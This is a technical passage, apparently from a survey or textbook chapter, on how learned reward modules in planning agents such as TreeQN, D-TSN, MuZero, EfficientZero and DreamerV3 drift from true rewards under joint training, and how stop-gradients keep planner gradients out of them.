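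The calculation treats $c$ as fixed, which is appropriate when the error has a permanent cause, such as the softmax average or a transition model that is too small. If training can correct $c$, the only minimum for any positive $\eta$ is at $r' = r$ and $c = q - r$. The reward may still drift during training. Suppose the reward starts out correct, $c$ starts 0.4 too low, and gradient descent changes both at the same rate. With $\eta = 1$, the reward error rises to about 0.11 and then returns to 0. With $\eta = 0$, the reward and $c$ each rise by 0.2, and the reward stays 0.2 too high. Even a small reward loss can therefore make a large difference to the final reward, if the other components can reach their correct values and training lasts long enough.

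A reward head also serves many transitions at once. If it must give the same output in several situations with different errors, the best $\delta$ is the average error divided by $1 + \eta$. Averaging largely cancels random errors but not systematic ones.

The size of $e$ matters as much as the weight. A value is a sum of many rewards, so a small relative error in it can be large compared with one reward. If returns are around 50 and each reward is 1, a 4% error in the value is 2. A weight of 1 would then leave the reward wrong by 1, as much as the reward itself. Knowing that $\eta = 1$ is therefore not enough to tell whether a module's outputs are close to the task's rewards.

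Finally, the formula applies only to the predicted rewards that the reward loss covers. In a task with four moves, a tree of depth two contains 20 predicted rewards, four for the first move and 16 for the second. After each real step, the loss on Q-values concerns only the move the agent chose, so it can change five of the 20: the reward for that move and the rewards for the four moves that could follow. The reward loss covers at most two of these five, those on the path the agent took, so the weight is in effect 0 for at least three.

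The reward loss still gives some training to branches the agent didn't take, because the reward head uses the same weights for every branch and the agent may take those moves at another time. But TreeQN's training reduces random exploration to one action in 20, so later in training the agent makes two random moves in a row only about once in 400 steps. The search can therefore depend on predicted rewards for sequences that the agent almost never tries.

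### TreeQN's results

Farquhar and colleagues first tested TreeQN on a box-pushing puzzle on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a goal and loses 0.2 whenever it or a box moves onto an obstacle. The obstacles do not block movement, so a penalty on them is part of the task's reward, unlike the wall penalties that value iteration networks learn. TreeQN clearly beat a DQN, even at depth one, and trees of depth two and three learned faster and reached higher returns. ATreeC did better than TreeQN, but its performance did not clearly change with depth.

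The table gives scores for some of the nine Atari games, each averaged over five runs. A2C is the standard policy-learning method that ATreeC builds on. The VPN scores come from Oh and colleagues, who averaged the best five of an unspecified number of runs.

| Game | VPN | DQN | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 | A2C | ATreeC, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,429 | 1,969 | 2,321 | 2,497 | 2,673 | 3,448 |
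| Crazy Climber | 54,119 | 71,623 | 107,983 | 104,932 | 102,776 | 102,546 |
| Enduro | 382 | 625 | 800 | 825 | 642 | 678 |
| Frostbite | 3,811 | 3,968 | 2,254 | 581 | 297 | 1,035 |
| Seaquest | 5,628 | 3,465 | 9,302 | 8,241 | 1,734 | 1,734 |

TreeQN beat the DQN on every game except Frostbite, where the scores varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Most of the improvement came at depth one, where the network only adds a predicted reward to the value of one predicted state. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the split between reward and later value, which they say makes each easier to learn. But the improvement could also come from the reward loss, because TreeQN had both the split and the loss, and the DQN had neither. The largest relative gain was on Seaquest, the game on which they had tuned the weight of that loss.

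TreeQN's lead over the VPN in the table is weak evidence for letting planner gradients into the reward head. The plain DQN that Farquhar and colleagues trained also beat the VPN on most games, so much of the lead probably comes from differences in the training set-up.

### Branches that the agent does not follow

Farquhar and colleagues found that the trained trees sometimes gave sensible values, scoring better sequences of actions above worse ones. But the agent often did not follow the highest-scoring branch. The researchers concluded that the trees are of limited use for interpretation, because they had found no way to ground the components strongly without sacrificing performance.

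A tree can be meaningful even if the agent departs from its plan, because an agent that plans again at every step sees one step further each time and can have good reasons to change course. Oh and colleagues note that the VPN's first plan also sometimes differs from the route it takes. But when the weight on state grounding is 0, little in TreeQN's training makes its predicted states match the real ones. The tree may then perform any computation that improves the Q-values, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that TreeQN could be regarded as a model-free network with an unusual structure.

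This limits what a reward loss can achieve. The reward head takes latent states as input, and its output on a branch means "the reward for firing after moving left" only if the latent state on that branch represents the situation after moving left. To raise the reward for surfacing in Seaquest, someone would need to know which latent states represent a submarine near the surface. At the root, the encoder computes the state from the screen, so an engineer can run the game to a known position and read off the immediate rewards. Deeper in the tree, a match between the outputs and the real rewards for the same actions doesn't show what else the latent state contains.

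### Differentiable Tree Search Networks

A full tree grows exponentially with depth. *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (Mittal and Lee, 2024) replaces it with a best-first search that expands ten nodes per decision. The network, D-TSN, has an encoder, a transition model, a reward module and a value module. It gives each unexpanded node a path value, which is the sum of the predicted rewards on the way to the node plus the node's own estimated value. It picks the next node to expand at random, with higher probabilities for higher path values. The choice is random because, if the search always took the best node, a tiny change in the network's weights could produce a different tree and a sudden jump in the loss.

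D-TSN's training combines four losses. The first compares the Q-values from the search with the returns in a fixed dataset. The second lowers the Q-values of actions that the dataset does not contain. The other two are a state loss, like the one that Farquhar and colleagues abandoned, and a squared loss on observed rewards. D-TSN applies the reward loss only at encodings of real states, whereas TreeQN also applies its reward loss at predicted states along the path taken. D-TSN therefore relies on the state loss to keep encoded and predicted states alike.

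Mittal and Lee chose the four weights by grid search and do not report them, so the formula $e/(1+\eta)$ can't give even a rough estimate. The formula also omits other effects of training on the reward module in D-TSN. The module's outputs help decide which node the search expands, and part of the gradient raises the path value of nodes whose expansion reduced the loss. A predicted reward could therefore rise because a branch is worth examining. The loss that lowers the Q-values of actions absent from the data also reaches the reward module, and it lowers predicted rewards simply because nobody took those actions.

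In the main test, a robot had to leave a walled hall on a 20 × 20 grid and reach a goal outside. The networks were trained on 1,000 optimal paths out of halls with two exits, then tested on halls with two exits and halls with one. The third method in the table uses the same modules and search as D-TSN, but no gradient passes through the search during training.

| Method | Two exits | One exit |
|---|---|---|
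| Q-network without deep search | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN, depth 2 | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Search with separately trained modules | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% |

More search at test time widened the gap. With 50 expansions instead of ten, D-TSN's success rate in halls with one exit rose slightly to 99.6%, while that of the separately trained model fell from 86.9% to 80.4%. Joint training evidently does not always tie a model to the planner's depth, although it seemed to in the QMDP-net experiments of Karkus and colleagues.

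Mittal and Lee attribute the difference to what happens off the expert's path. An optimal policy never walks into a wall, so the data don't include the result of hitting one. A separately trained model may predict that the robot can pass through it, and a longer search finds more of these false shortcuts. In joint training, a false shortcut produces a Q-value that is inconsistent with the data, and the gradient lowers the estimates along that branch.

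Those estimates include the predicted rewards. A lower predicted reward for walking into a wall would suit the task, where a collision is a failure, but the reward loss has no examples of collisions and so doesn't constrain that prediction. The paper does not report whether the corrections changed the reward module or the value module, so the most useful part of joint training may well have happened where no observed rewards tie the reward module to its meaning.

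Removing the auxiliary losses lowered D-TSN's success rate from 99.3% to 91.1% in halls with one exit. The ablation removed them together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward loss. Even without these losses, D-TSN did better than separate training.

### Later search networks

*Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences* (Mittal, Kang and Lee, 2025) applies D-TSN where only sequences of actions and observations are available. If the demonstrations don't record rewards, a reward loss has nothing to fit, so the reward module can't be grounded in the usual way. The module would then have to learn its outputs from the search loss, as the Predictron's does.

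The evidence on how far a component can drift when trained only on the final result is clearer for values than for rewards, because of an experiment in *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024). AlphaZero, a game-playing program, searches with a network that predicts values and good actions, and normally trains that network to predict accurately. *AlphaZeroES* kept the search and the network but trained directly for a high score, by making small random changes to the weights and favouring those that scored better. In a grid task with 20 targets to visit, the new agent outscored AlphaZero, but its value and action predictions did not become noticeably more accurate during training. The search used the environment's true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether a learned reward would drift. But the "value" output guided a better search without becoming a good prediction of value, and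 a reward output trained the same way could also improve the search without predicting reward accurately.

Several recent planners get their rewards or evaluations from a separate source. *WorldPlanner* (2025) searches with a learned video model of a robot's surroundings. It scores the imagined futures with a hand-written function of tracked positions, or with a model trained on video to estimate progress through a task. In driving, *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing simulator both to predict the next state and to evaluate it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) is closer to TreeQN because it trains a network to improve plans with gradients that pass through a world model. But it trains the world model beforehand, and a separate critic learns to evaluate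 the imagined outcomes. On several navigation and robot-arm tasks, its planner matched or beat existing ones with a thousandth of the simulated rollouts that the strongest alternative needed.

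## Reward prediction in MuZero and the theory of value-equivalent models

Like the Value Prediction Network, MuZero trains its reward predictions to match observed rewards and passes no gradient through its search. MuZero performs far better than the Value Prediction Network, so it is the most important test of whether a reward loss keeps a reward module accurate in a strong agent.

### Three functions and a search

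Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ encodes past observations as a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state, so the reward module and the transition model are parts of the same function. The prediction function $f$ outputs a value and a policy prior, a learned guess at good actions.

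At every real step, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences by one node per simulation. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ counts how often earlier simulations took that action, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term favours actions that the policy prior rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches an untried action, $g$ computes its reward and next latent state, and $f$ evaluates that state. The search then estimates the return of the whole path as

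$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{i-1} r^i + \gamma^k v^k$$

and updates the Q-values along it. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses an action at random, usually favouring those with the most visits.

The predicted rewards matter more in some games than in others. In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward is the result (−1, 0 or +1), given on the last move. If a mid-game search doesn't reach the end, the correct reward is 0 at every node, and the choice of move should depend only on the values and the policy prior. Most Atari games give points throughout, so the sum of rewards affects many more decisions.

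### The joint loss

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation, and applies $g$ for $K$ steps using the actions the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K$ to 5. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c_2\|\theta\|^2$$

The reward target $u_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The value target $z_{t+k}$ is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next few observed rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is each action's share of the search visits. The last term penalises large weights. The reward loss starts at $k=1$ because no action precedes the first state.

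No term in MuZero's loss gives the latent state a target. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and exists only to support the predictions. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of the same approach in linear systems, says the dynamics are learned implicitly, through predictions made from later latent states.

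MuZero's loss compares the predicted reward with one target and the predicted value with another, and never trains their sum, so a reward error can't cancel a value error as it can in TreeQN's main loss. If the value is 0.4 too low, raising the predicted reward by 0.4 doesn't reduce any term in the loss. The value and policy losses can still affect the reward output, because they change the encoder and any layers of $g$ that its reward and next-state outputs share.

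### Value equivalence

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people often describe MuZero as learning a value-equivalent model. The term comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the Bellman update for a policy $\pi$, which turns any function $v$ of the state into another:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

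A model consists of rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde P$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the update computed with them. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to learn a model that produces the same Bellman updates as the true environment for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, rather than to predict every detail of the next state. Enlarging either set leaves fewer equivalent models, and if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains.

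For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is the earlier formula for a matching reward, with $v$ in place of $V^*$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - \tilde P(s'|s,a)\big]\, v(s')$$

But the same reward must now satisfy the equation for every function in $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes the function that is 0 everywhere, the right-hand side is 0 for that function, so the reward must equal the true reward. Whether value equivalence allows false rewards therefore depends on which functions the designers include in $\mathcal{V}$.

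The experiments by Grimm and colleagues used value equivalence only to learn the transitions. They fitted the rewards to observed rewards with a squared loss, so the rewards were not free to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. In small navigation and control tasks, these transition models led to better policies than models trained to predict next states, especially when the models were small.

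### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose $\mathcal{V}$. If one applies the Bellman update for a policy again and again, the result approaches that policy's value function, whatever function one starts from. A model is therefore proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ its correct value:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

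They prove that if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), then the best policy in a value-equivalent model is also the best in the environment. Many models can be value-equivalent in this sense and still describe the environment inaccurately.

In the A–B–G task, a value-equivalent model can be wrong about both the reward and the transition for a single move. Suppose the model is correct except that moving right from B leaves the agent in B and pays 0.1, instead of ending the episode and paying 1. A policy that moves right in B then collects 0.1 at every step forever, which is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the correct value. A policy that chooses to stay in B never uses that move. All four deterministic policies therefore have the right value in every state, and planning with the model sends the agent to G.

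For a policy that moves right in B only half the time, the model gives B a value of 0.5, but the true value is about 0.91. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that requiring correct values only for deterministic policies can allow more models than requiring them for random policies too. They regard the larger set as an advantage because a small network is more likely to be able to represent one of the models in it.

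The extra models are less helpful to someone who wants to edit the reward. Suppose the reward for reaching G drops by 0.5. The agent should still go there for the remaining 0.5, but subtracting 0.5 from the model's reward of 0.1 gives −0.4, so the planner stays in B. A stronger test, which checks more policies, rules out the stay-put model from the earlier example, because that model gives A a value of 0.9 instead of 0 when the agent moves right in A and then stays in B. The stronger test does not rule out the model with a single false move.

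In a larger example, Grimm and colleagues plotted an agent's paths through a grid of four rooms. In a randomly chosen proper value equivalent model, the agent made many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow. They say that these errors must "balance out", since every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. The plot shows only the paths, so it is unclear how much of the balancing came from the rewards.

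### What the reward loss rules out

MuZero's loss is stricter than proper value equivalence in one respect, which is that it penalizes errors in predicted reward. The false model of B predicts a reward of 0.1 where the agent observes 1, so a squared reward loss is 0.81 for that move. Setting the reward to 1 without correcting the transition would make the value of B far too high, so training on correct values has to correct the transition too.

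Grimm and colleagues analyze a simplified MuZero loss with squared errors and no policy term. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the squared proper value equivalence error for the agent's current policy is at most a constant times the expected loss. Driving this loss to zero would therefore give a model with the right values for that policy. A model with the right values can still have a nonzero loss, because its rewards can be wrong and the loss includes a separate error for the reward at each step.

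A model with correct rewards can still have wrong transitions. For a single value function, the formula then requires only that the true and predicted next states have the same expected value. In the A–B–G task with $V^*$, a model could represent staying in A as moving to B with probability 0.9 and to G with probability 0.1, since both give an expected next value of 0.9.

Training over several steps also penalizes this error if the agent sometimes stays in A and then moves right. The reward for that second move is 0, but the false model predicts 0.9. MuZero's $K$-step loss thus requires each latent state to let the model predict the rewards that the agent observed over the next few steps. It doesn't require the latent state to contain anything that has no effect on rewards, values or policies, and it doesn't directly train the model on action sequences absent from the data.

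The guarantee for one policy is also much weaker than the guarantee for all deterministic policies, which is what planning needs. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a value loss for them. This slightly improved MuZero's median Atari score.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem that arises when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. If a model samples the next state with the correct probabilities, the squared difference between the value of its sample and the value of an independently observed state averages 2. A model that always predicts a state worth 1 is wrong but has an average loss of only 1. The paper shows that subtracting the variance of the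 model's predictions from the loss fixes this problem for learning the model, but that learning correct values for individual states requires a separate loss.

The original MuZero has a deterministic transition model, which avoids the problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough for correct one-step values even in a random environment. But under a squared loss, its reward output there would be an average. If a move gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the best single prediction is 1, which the agent never receives. Someone comparing the output with individual rewards would see an error at every step, even though the module is as accurate as it can be.

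### How far the learned rewards are reliable

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested trained agents directly. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent controls a landing spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They encoded a real state, ran the model through a sequence of actions, and added up the predicted rewards. The error was the absolute difference from the rewards for the same actions in the real environment:

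$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_t^k\Big|$$

The sum contains no estimate from the value head. It tests the predicted rewards and the latent states used to predict them, although He and colleagues call it a value prediction error.

For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizons were the same as in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout), so the growth did not come from running the model for more steps than it was trained on.

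He and colleagues then evaluated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and throughout training. The trend seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' choices became less random.

A further experiment used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, even though those policies were better. Accuracy depended on how similar a policy's behaviour was to the behaviour seen in training, rather than on how well the policy performed. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because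 rewards over five steps hardly differ between policies.

These results give reason to trust a reward head trained on observed rewards only near the behaviour that produced its training data. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. A head that always output 1 would have almost no error on a good agent's play over ten steps, and would fail only on action sequences that drop the pole. People checking an agent's goals would often want to know how it evaluates such outcomes, which a competent agent rarely produces.

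The error measure could also miss mistakes in individual rewards. A reward predicted one step early changes the sum only through the discount factor, and a reward that is 1 too high can cancel a later one that is 1 too low. A low error in the sum is enough for the search, but not for an engineer who wants to read the reward for a single action.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model could support planning by itself. They replaced the value head at the leaves of the search tree with random action sequences run in the model, so that every estimate in the tree came from predicted rewards. They then compared a search guided by the policy prior with a "free" search that gave all actions equal prior probability.

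Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy prior guided the search, planning with the learned model did better than choosing actions from the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with that from the true model. In Breakout, planning with the learned model did not beat the prior.

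He et al. suggest that the prior keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found that the imagined paths had smaller errors when the prior guided the search than when it did not. A successful MuZero agent could therefore have a reward module that is badly wrong on branches its search seldom visits. Changing the reward may send the search into these branches, because a new goal can require behaviour the agent has never tried.

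A free search can choose badly because $g$ outputs the wrong reward for a correct latent state, or because it outputs the right reward for a latent state that represents the wrong situation. The failures therefore do not show that the reward head was at fault.

### Errors in the reward head and in its input

One can separate these two errors by comparing an imagined latent state with the encoding of the real state that follows the same actions. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the reward output of $g$, $s_t^k$ the latent state after $k$ imagined steps from time $t$, and $s_{t+k}^0$ the encoding of the state the agent actually reached. If the real reward for the next action is $u$, then

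$$\rho(s_t^k,a) - u = \big[\rho(s_t^k,a) - \rho(s_{t+k}^0,a)\big] + \big[\rho(s_{t+k}^0,a) - u\big]$$

The first bracket is the part of the error that comes from predicting the state with the model instead of encoding it from an observation. The second is the reward head's error on the encoding of a real state.

He and colleagues sum the left-hand side over the whole sequence, so in general their results cannot be used to separate errors in the head from errors in the latent states. The short horizons provide some evidence, because at the first step the head always receives the encoding of a real state. The low errors there suggest that, for familiar actions, the head itself is accurate and the growth in error over longer horizons comes mostly from the latent states. There is no comparable evidence for unfamiliar sequences, where the head may have had little training on an action in that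 state, the latent state may be inaccurate, or both.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, had already found that imagined and encoded states can look quite different. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, with a latent state of only four numbers. They then plotted one successful run in two ways. For one path, they encoded every observation. For the other, they encoded only the first and applied $g$ with the recorded actions. The two paths should represent the same events, but they occupied separate regions of the latent space. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

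The loss permits this because nothing in it trains imagined states to match the encodings of the corresponding real states. The reward head may still give correct rewards in both regions, since training includes both. With $K=5$, one of the five predicted rewards in each training sequence uses an encoded state and four use imagined ones. But an engineer who worked out which encodings mean "at the top of the hill" could not assume that the same numbers mean the same thing inside the search.

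The layout of the encoded states also reflected value. Some states with similar positions and speeds but very different values were encoded far apart, because the car could not move directly from one to the other. De Vries and colleagues proposed two extra losses to bring imagined and encoded states together. One penalises the distance between them, and the other trains a decoder to reconstruct the real observation from the imagined state.

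Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, came closer to separating the errors. They trained agents on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, and measured errors in latent states, values, policies and, for Atari, rewards. For each step, they compared the predicted reward with the observed one and the predicted latent state with the encoding of the real state. They used 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning, whose positions the trained agent would rarely reach. The errors generally grew as the model predicted further ahead and were generally larger on the early games. This extends He and colleagues' finding from unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar states.

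Their reward errors are for predictions five steps after the last real observation, or for predictions that run from the start of the game. Isolating the reward head would also require its errors one step after an observation. Their agents also differ from the original MuZero. All of them had a decoder loss, and the Atari agents had a loss that kept imagined and encoded states consistent.

The decoded pictures are hard to interpret as evidence about rewards. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even from the encoding of a real screen, yet the agent scored 359 on average, compared with 383 for an agent trained without a decoder. An agent probably could not score so well without tracking the ball, so the latent state probably contained information that the decoder did not recover.

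### EfficientZero's value prefix

In EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for learning from little data, the designers changed what the reward module predicts. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, noticed that the search only ever needs the sum of the rewards along a path. They therefore replaced the separate reward predictions with a prediction of that sum, which they call the value prefix:

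$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

A long short-term memory network reads the latent states along the path and outputs the prefix after each step. The search then adds the discounted value of the last state, as in MuZero.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the reason with Pong. A person who sees the ball heading past a stationary paddle can easily tell that the player will lose the point, but not in exactly which frame, and a reward head has to predict the frame.

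A calculation shows how the two losses treat a mistake in timing. Suppose the model predicts five steps ahead, and the agent loses a point at the third step, for a reward of −1. The calculation uses squared errors and no discounting.

| Prediction | Loss on single rewards | Loss on value prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Point lost at step 3 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Point lost at step 4 | 2 | 1 |
| No point lost | 1 | 3 |

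When the model predicts single rewards, predicting a lost point one step late produces twice as much error as not predicting it at all, because the model is wrong both at the step where the reward occurred and at the step where it expected the reward. When the model predicts prefixes, a late prediction is wrong only until the predicted loss of the point arrives, whereas missing the event makes every later prefix wrong. Penalizing a missed event more than a late prediction is much better for planning, since the search depends on whether the point will be lost and very little on the exact frame.

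Ye and colleagues compared predicting single rewards with predicting prefixes on a fixed set of 100,000 steps from a half-trained Pong agent. Predicting single rewards gave a lower training loss, but predicting prefixes gave a much smaller error on held-out data after five imagined steps. A low training loss on observed rewards was therefore a misleading guide to how well the module would work in a search.

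They also removed EfficientZero's main additions one at a time and trained each resulting version on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. Scores are percentages of human performance.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |

The value prefix roughly doubled the median score, though Ye and colleagues say it seemed to help less later in training. Part of the benefit may come from the memory network, which can use earlier states on the path, rather than from the new target.

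The consistency loss mattered more. It pulls imagined latent states towards the encodings of real ones, much like the first loss that de Vries and colleagues proposed, which gave mixed results on two simpler tasks. Ye and colleagues trained decoders on frozen agents to reconstruct real screens. The decoders could do this from encoded states with or without the consistency loss, but from imagined states only with it. Without it, the imagined states had either lost the information or stored it in a form the decoder could not use.

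The value prefix still has a measurable meaning, because its target is a sum of observed rewards, but it no longer gives the reward for an action directly. To recover that reward, one has to subtract the previous prefix and undo the discounting, and the result can depend on the whole imagined path rather than only on the latest state and action. Editing the reward is also harder, because adding a reward of 1 for some event means adding its discounted value to the prefix at that step and to every later prefix on the path. If an engineer changed only the output at the event, the bonus would count when a search path ended there but disappear when the path was extended by another step.

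## Keeping planner gradients out of the reward module

MuZero's value and policy losses can still change the encoder that supplies the reward head's input. For more protection, designers can use gradient isolation, which blocks chosen losses from changing chosen components. They usually do this with a stop-gradient operation, written sg. It passes a number forward unchanged but sets its derivative to zero, so the components that produced the number receive no gradient through it.

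### Where designers can put the barrier

Let $\hat r = \rho_w(z)$ be the output of a reward head with weights $w$, and let $z = h_\phi(o)$ be the latent state that an encoder with weights $\phi$ computes from an observation $o$. If the planner's loss $L$ depends on $\hat r$, it can change the module's output in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r}\,\frac{\partial \rho_w}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r}\,\frac{\partial \rho_w}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi} + \dots$$

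The dots stand for gradients that reach the encoder through other components, such as a value head.

| Barrier | Route for drift that stays open |
|---|---|
| The planner's loss cannot change the head's weights | It can still move the latent states, and the head adjusts only where the agent observes rewards |
| It cannot change the encoder or transition model either | Behaviour still determines the training data, and planning favours states whose reward the head overestimates |
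| The head is frozen | Any loss that changes the encoder or transition model can change the head's input |
| A hand-written function computes the reward from decoded observations | The decoded observations can be wrong |

Blocking only the head's weights does less than one might expect. Suppose the planner's loss would be lowest with a reward error of $e$. When the planner's loss and a reward loss of weight $\eta$ both train everything, the error settles at $e/(1+\eta)$, as in the TreeQN calculation. Now let the planner's loss reach the encoder through the head, but not the head's own weights. In the simplest case, the output is the sum of one number set by the encoder and another set by the head, and both learn at the same rate. The reward error $\delta$ then changes at a rate proportional to

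$$e - (1+2\eta)\,\delta$$

and settles at $e/(1+2\eta)$. For $e = 0.4$ and $\eta = 1$, the barrier reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.13. Meanwhile the encoder's number keeps rising and the head's number keeps falling to compensate. If some other loss eventually holds the encoder still, the head catches up and the error goes to zero, but only in states with observed rewards.

Freezing the head removes even this correction. In the A–B–G task, suppose a frozen head outputs the first number in a latent vector for each state and action. At first that number is correctly 1 for moving right from B and 0 otherwise. If the agent plans with the stay-put model and the planner's loss can change the encoder, training can move the number to 0.1 for moving right from B and 0.09 for moving right from A. The head then outputs the false reward that matches this model, although none of its weights have changed.

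A frozen reward head can also go wrong when no planner gradient passes through it. If the encoder swaps the first and second numbers in every latent vector and the value head swaps the matching weights, the values and the value loss stay the same. But the frozen head still applies its old weights to the swapped numbers, so its output no longer means what it did. Training is unlikely to make an exact swap, but smaller changes in the layout of the latent space have the same kind of effect. To prevent this, designers have to freeze everything that produces the head's input or keep training the head on observed rewards.

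A hand-written reward on decoded observations has no weights to drift, and it works with any latent layout from which the decoder can reconstruct observations. However, the decoder might leave out details the function depends on. In experiments by Guei and colleagues, decoded Breakout screens lacked the ball even though the agent played well. A hand-written function that relied on locating the ball in those screens would have failed, and changing the planner's gradients would not have fixed it.

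### Where the gradients stop in Dreamer

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. It has a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates values. The reward head is a one-layer network inside the world model, and its loss is part of

$$-\log p(x_t|z_t,h_t) - \log p(r_t|z_t,h_t) - \log p(c_t|z_t,h_t)$$

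Here the latent state consists of $h_t$, which summarises the past, and $z_t$, which encodes the current observation. The three terms train the model to reconstruct the observation $x_t$, predict the observed reward $r_t$, and predict whether the episode continues ($c_t$). Further losses, absent from the original MuZero, pull predicted and encoded states together. The reward head's output weights start at zero because Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialised head could predict large rewards and delay learning.

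The actor never trains on real outcomes directly. It starts from the encoding of a recorded observation, and the world model then imagines about 15 steps of the actor's behaviour. The reward head assigns a reward to each step, and the critic estimates what follows. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, the actor's loss is

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1,S)}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

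where $R_t$ is the estimated return from predicted rewards and later values, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $S$ measures the typical spread of returns. The stop-gradient turns the return into a plain number. Training can therefore make the actor choose actions with high predicted rewards, but it can't make the reward head predict higher rewards for the actions that the actor already chooses.

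A gradient can also pass through a reward head without changing its weights. For continuous control, DreamerV2 differentiates the predicted return with respect to the actor's actions, which requires derivatives of the reward head and transition model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) explains that the world model stays fixed during this step and only the actor's weights change.

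DreamerV3 is slightly less isolated, because its critic also trains on recorded experience and gradients from value prediction help shape the latent states. While an agent explores without a task, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) turns off the value loss that shapes the representation and puts a stop-gradient in front of the reward predictor. Task rewards can then train the predictor but cannot change the world model.

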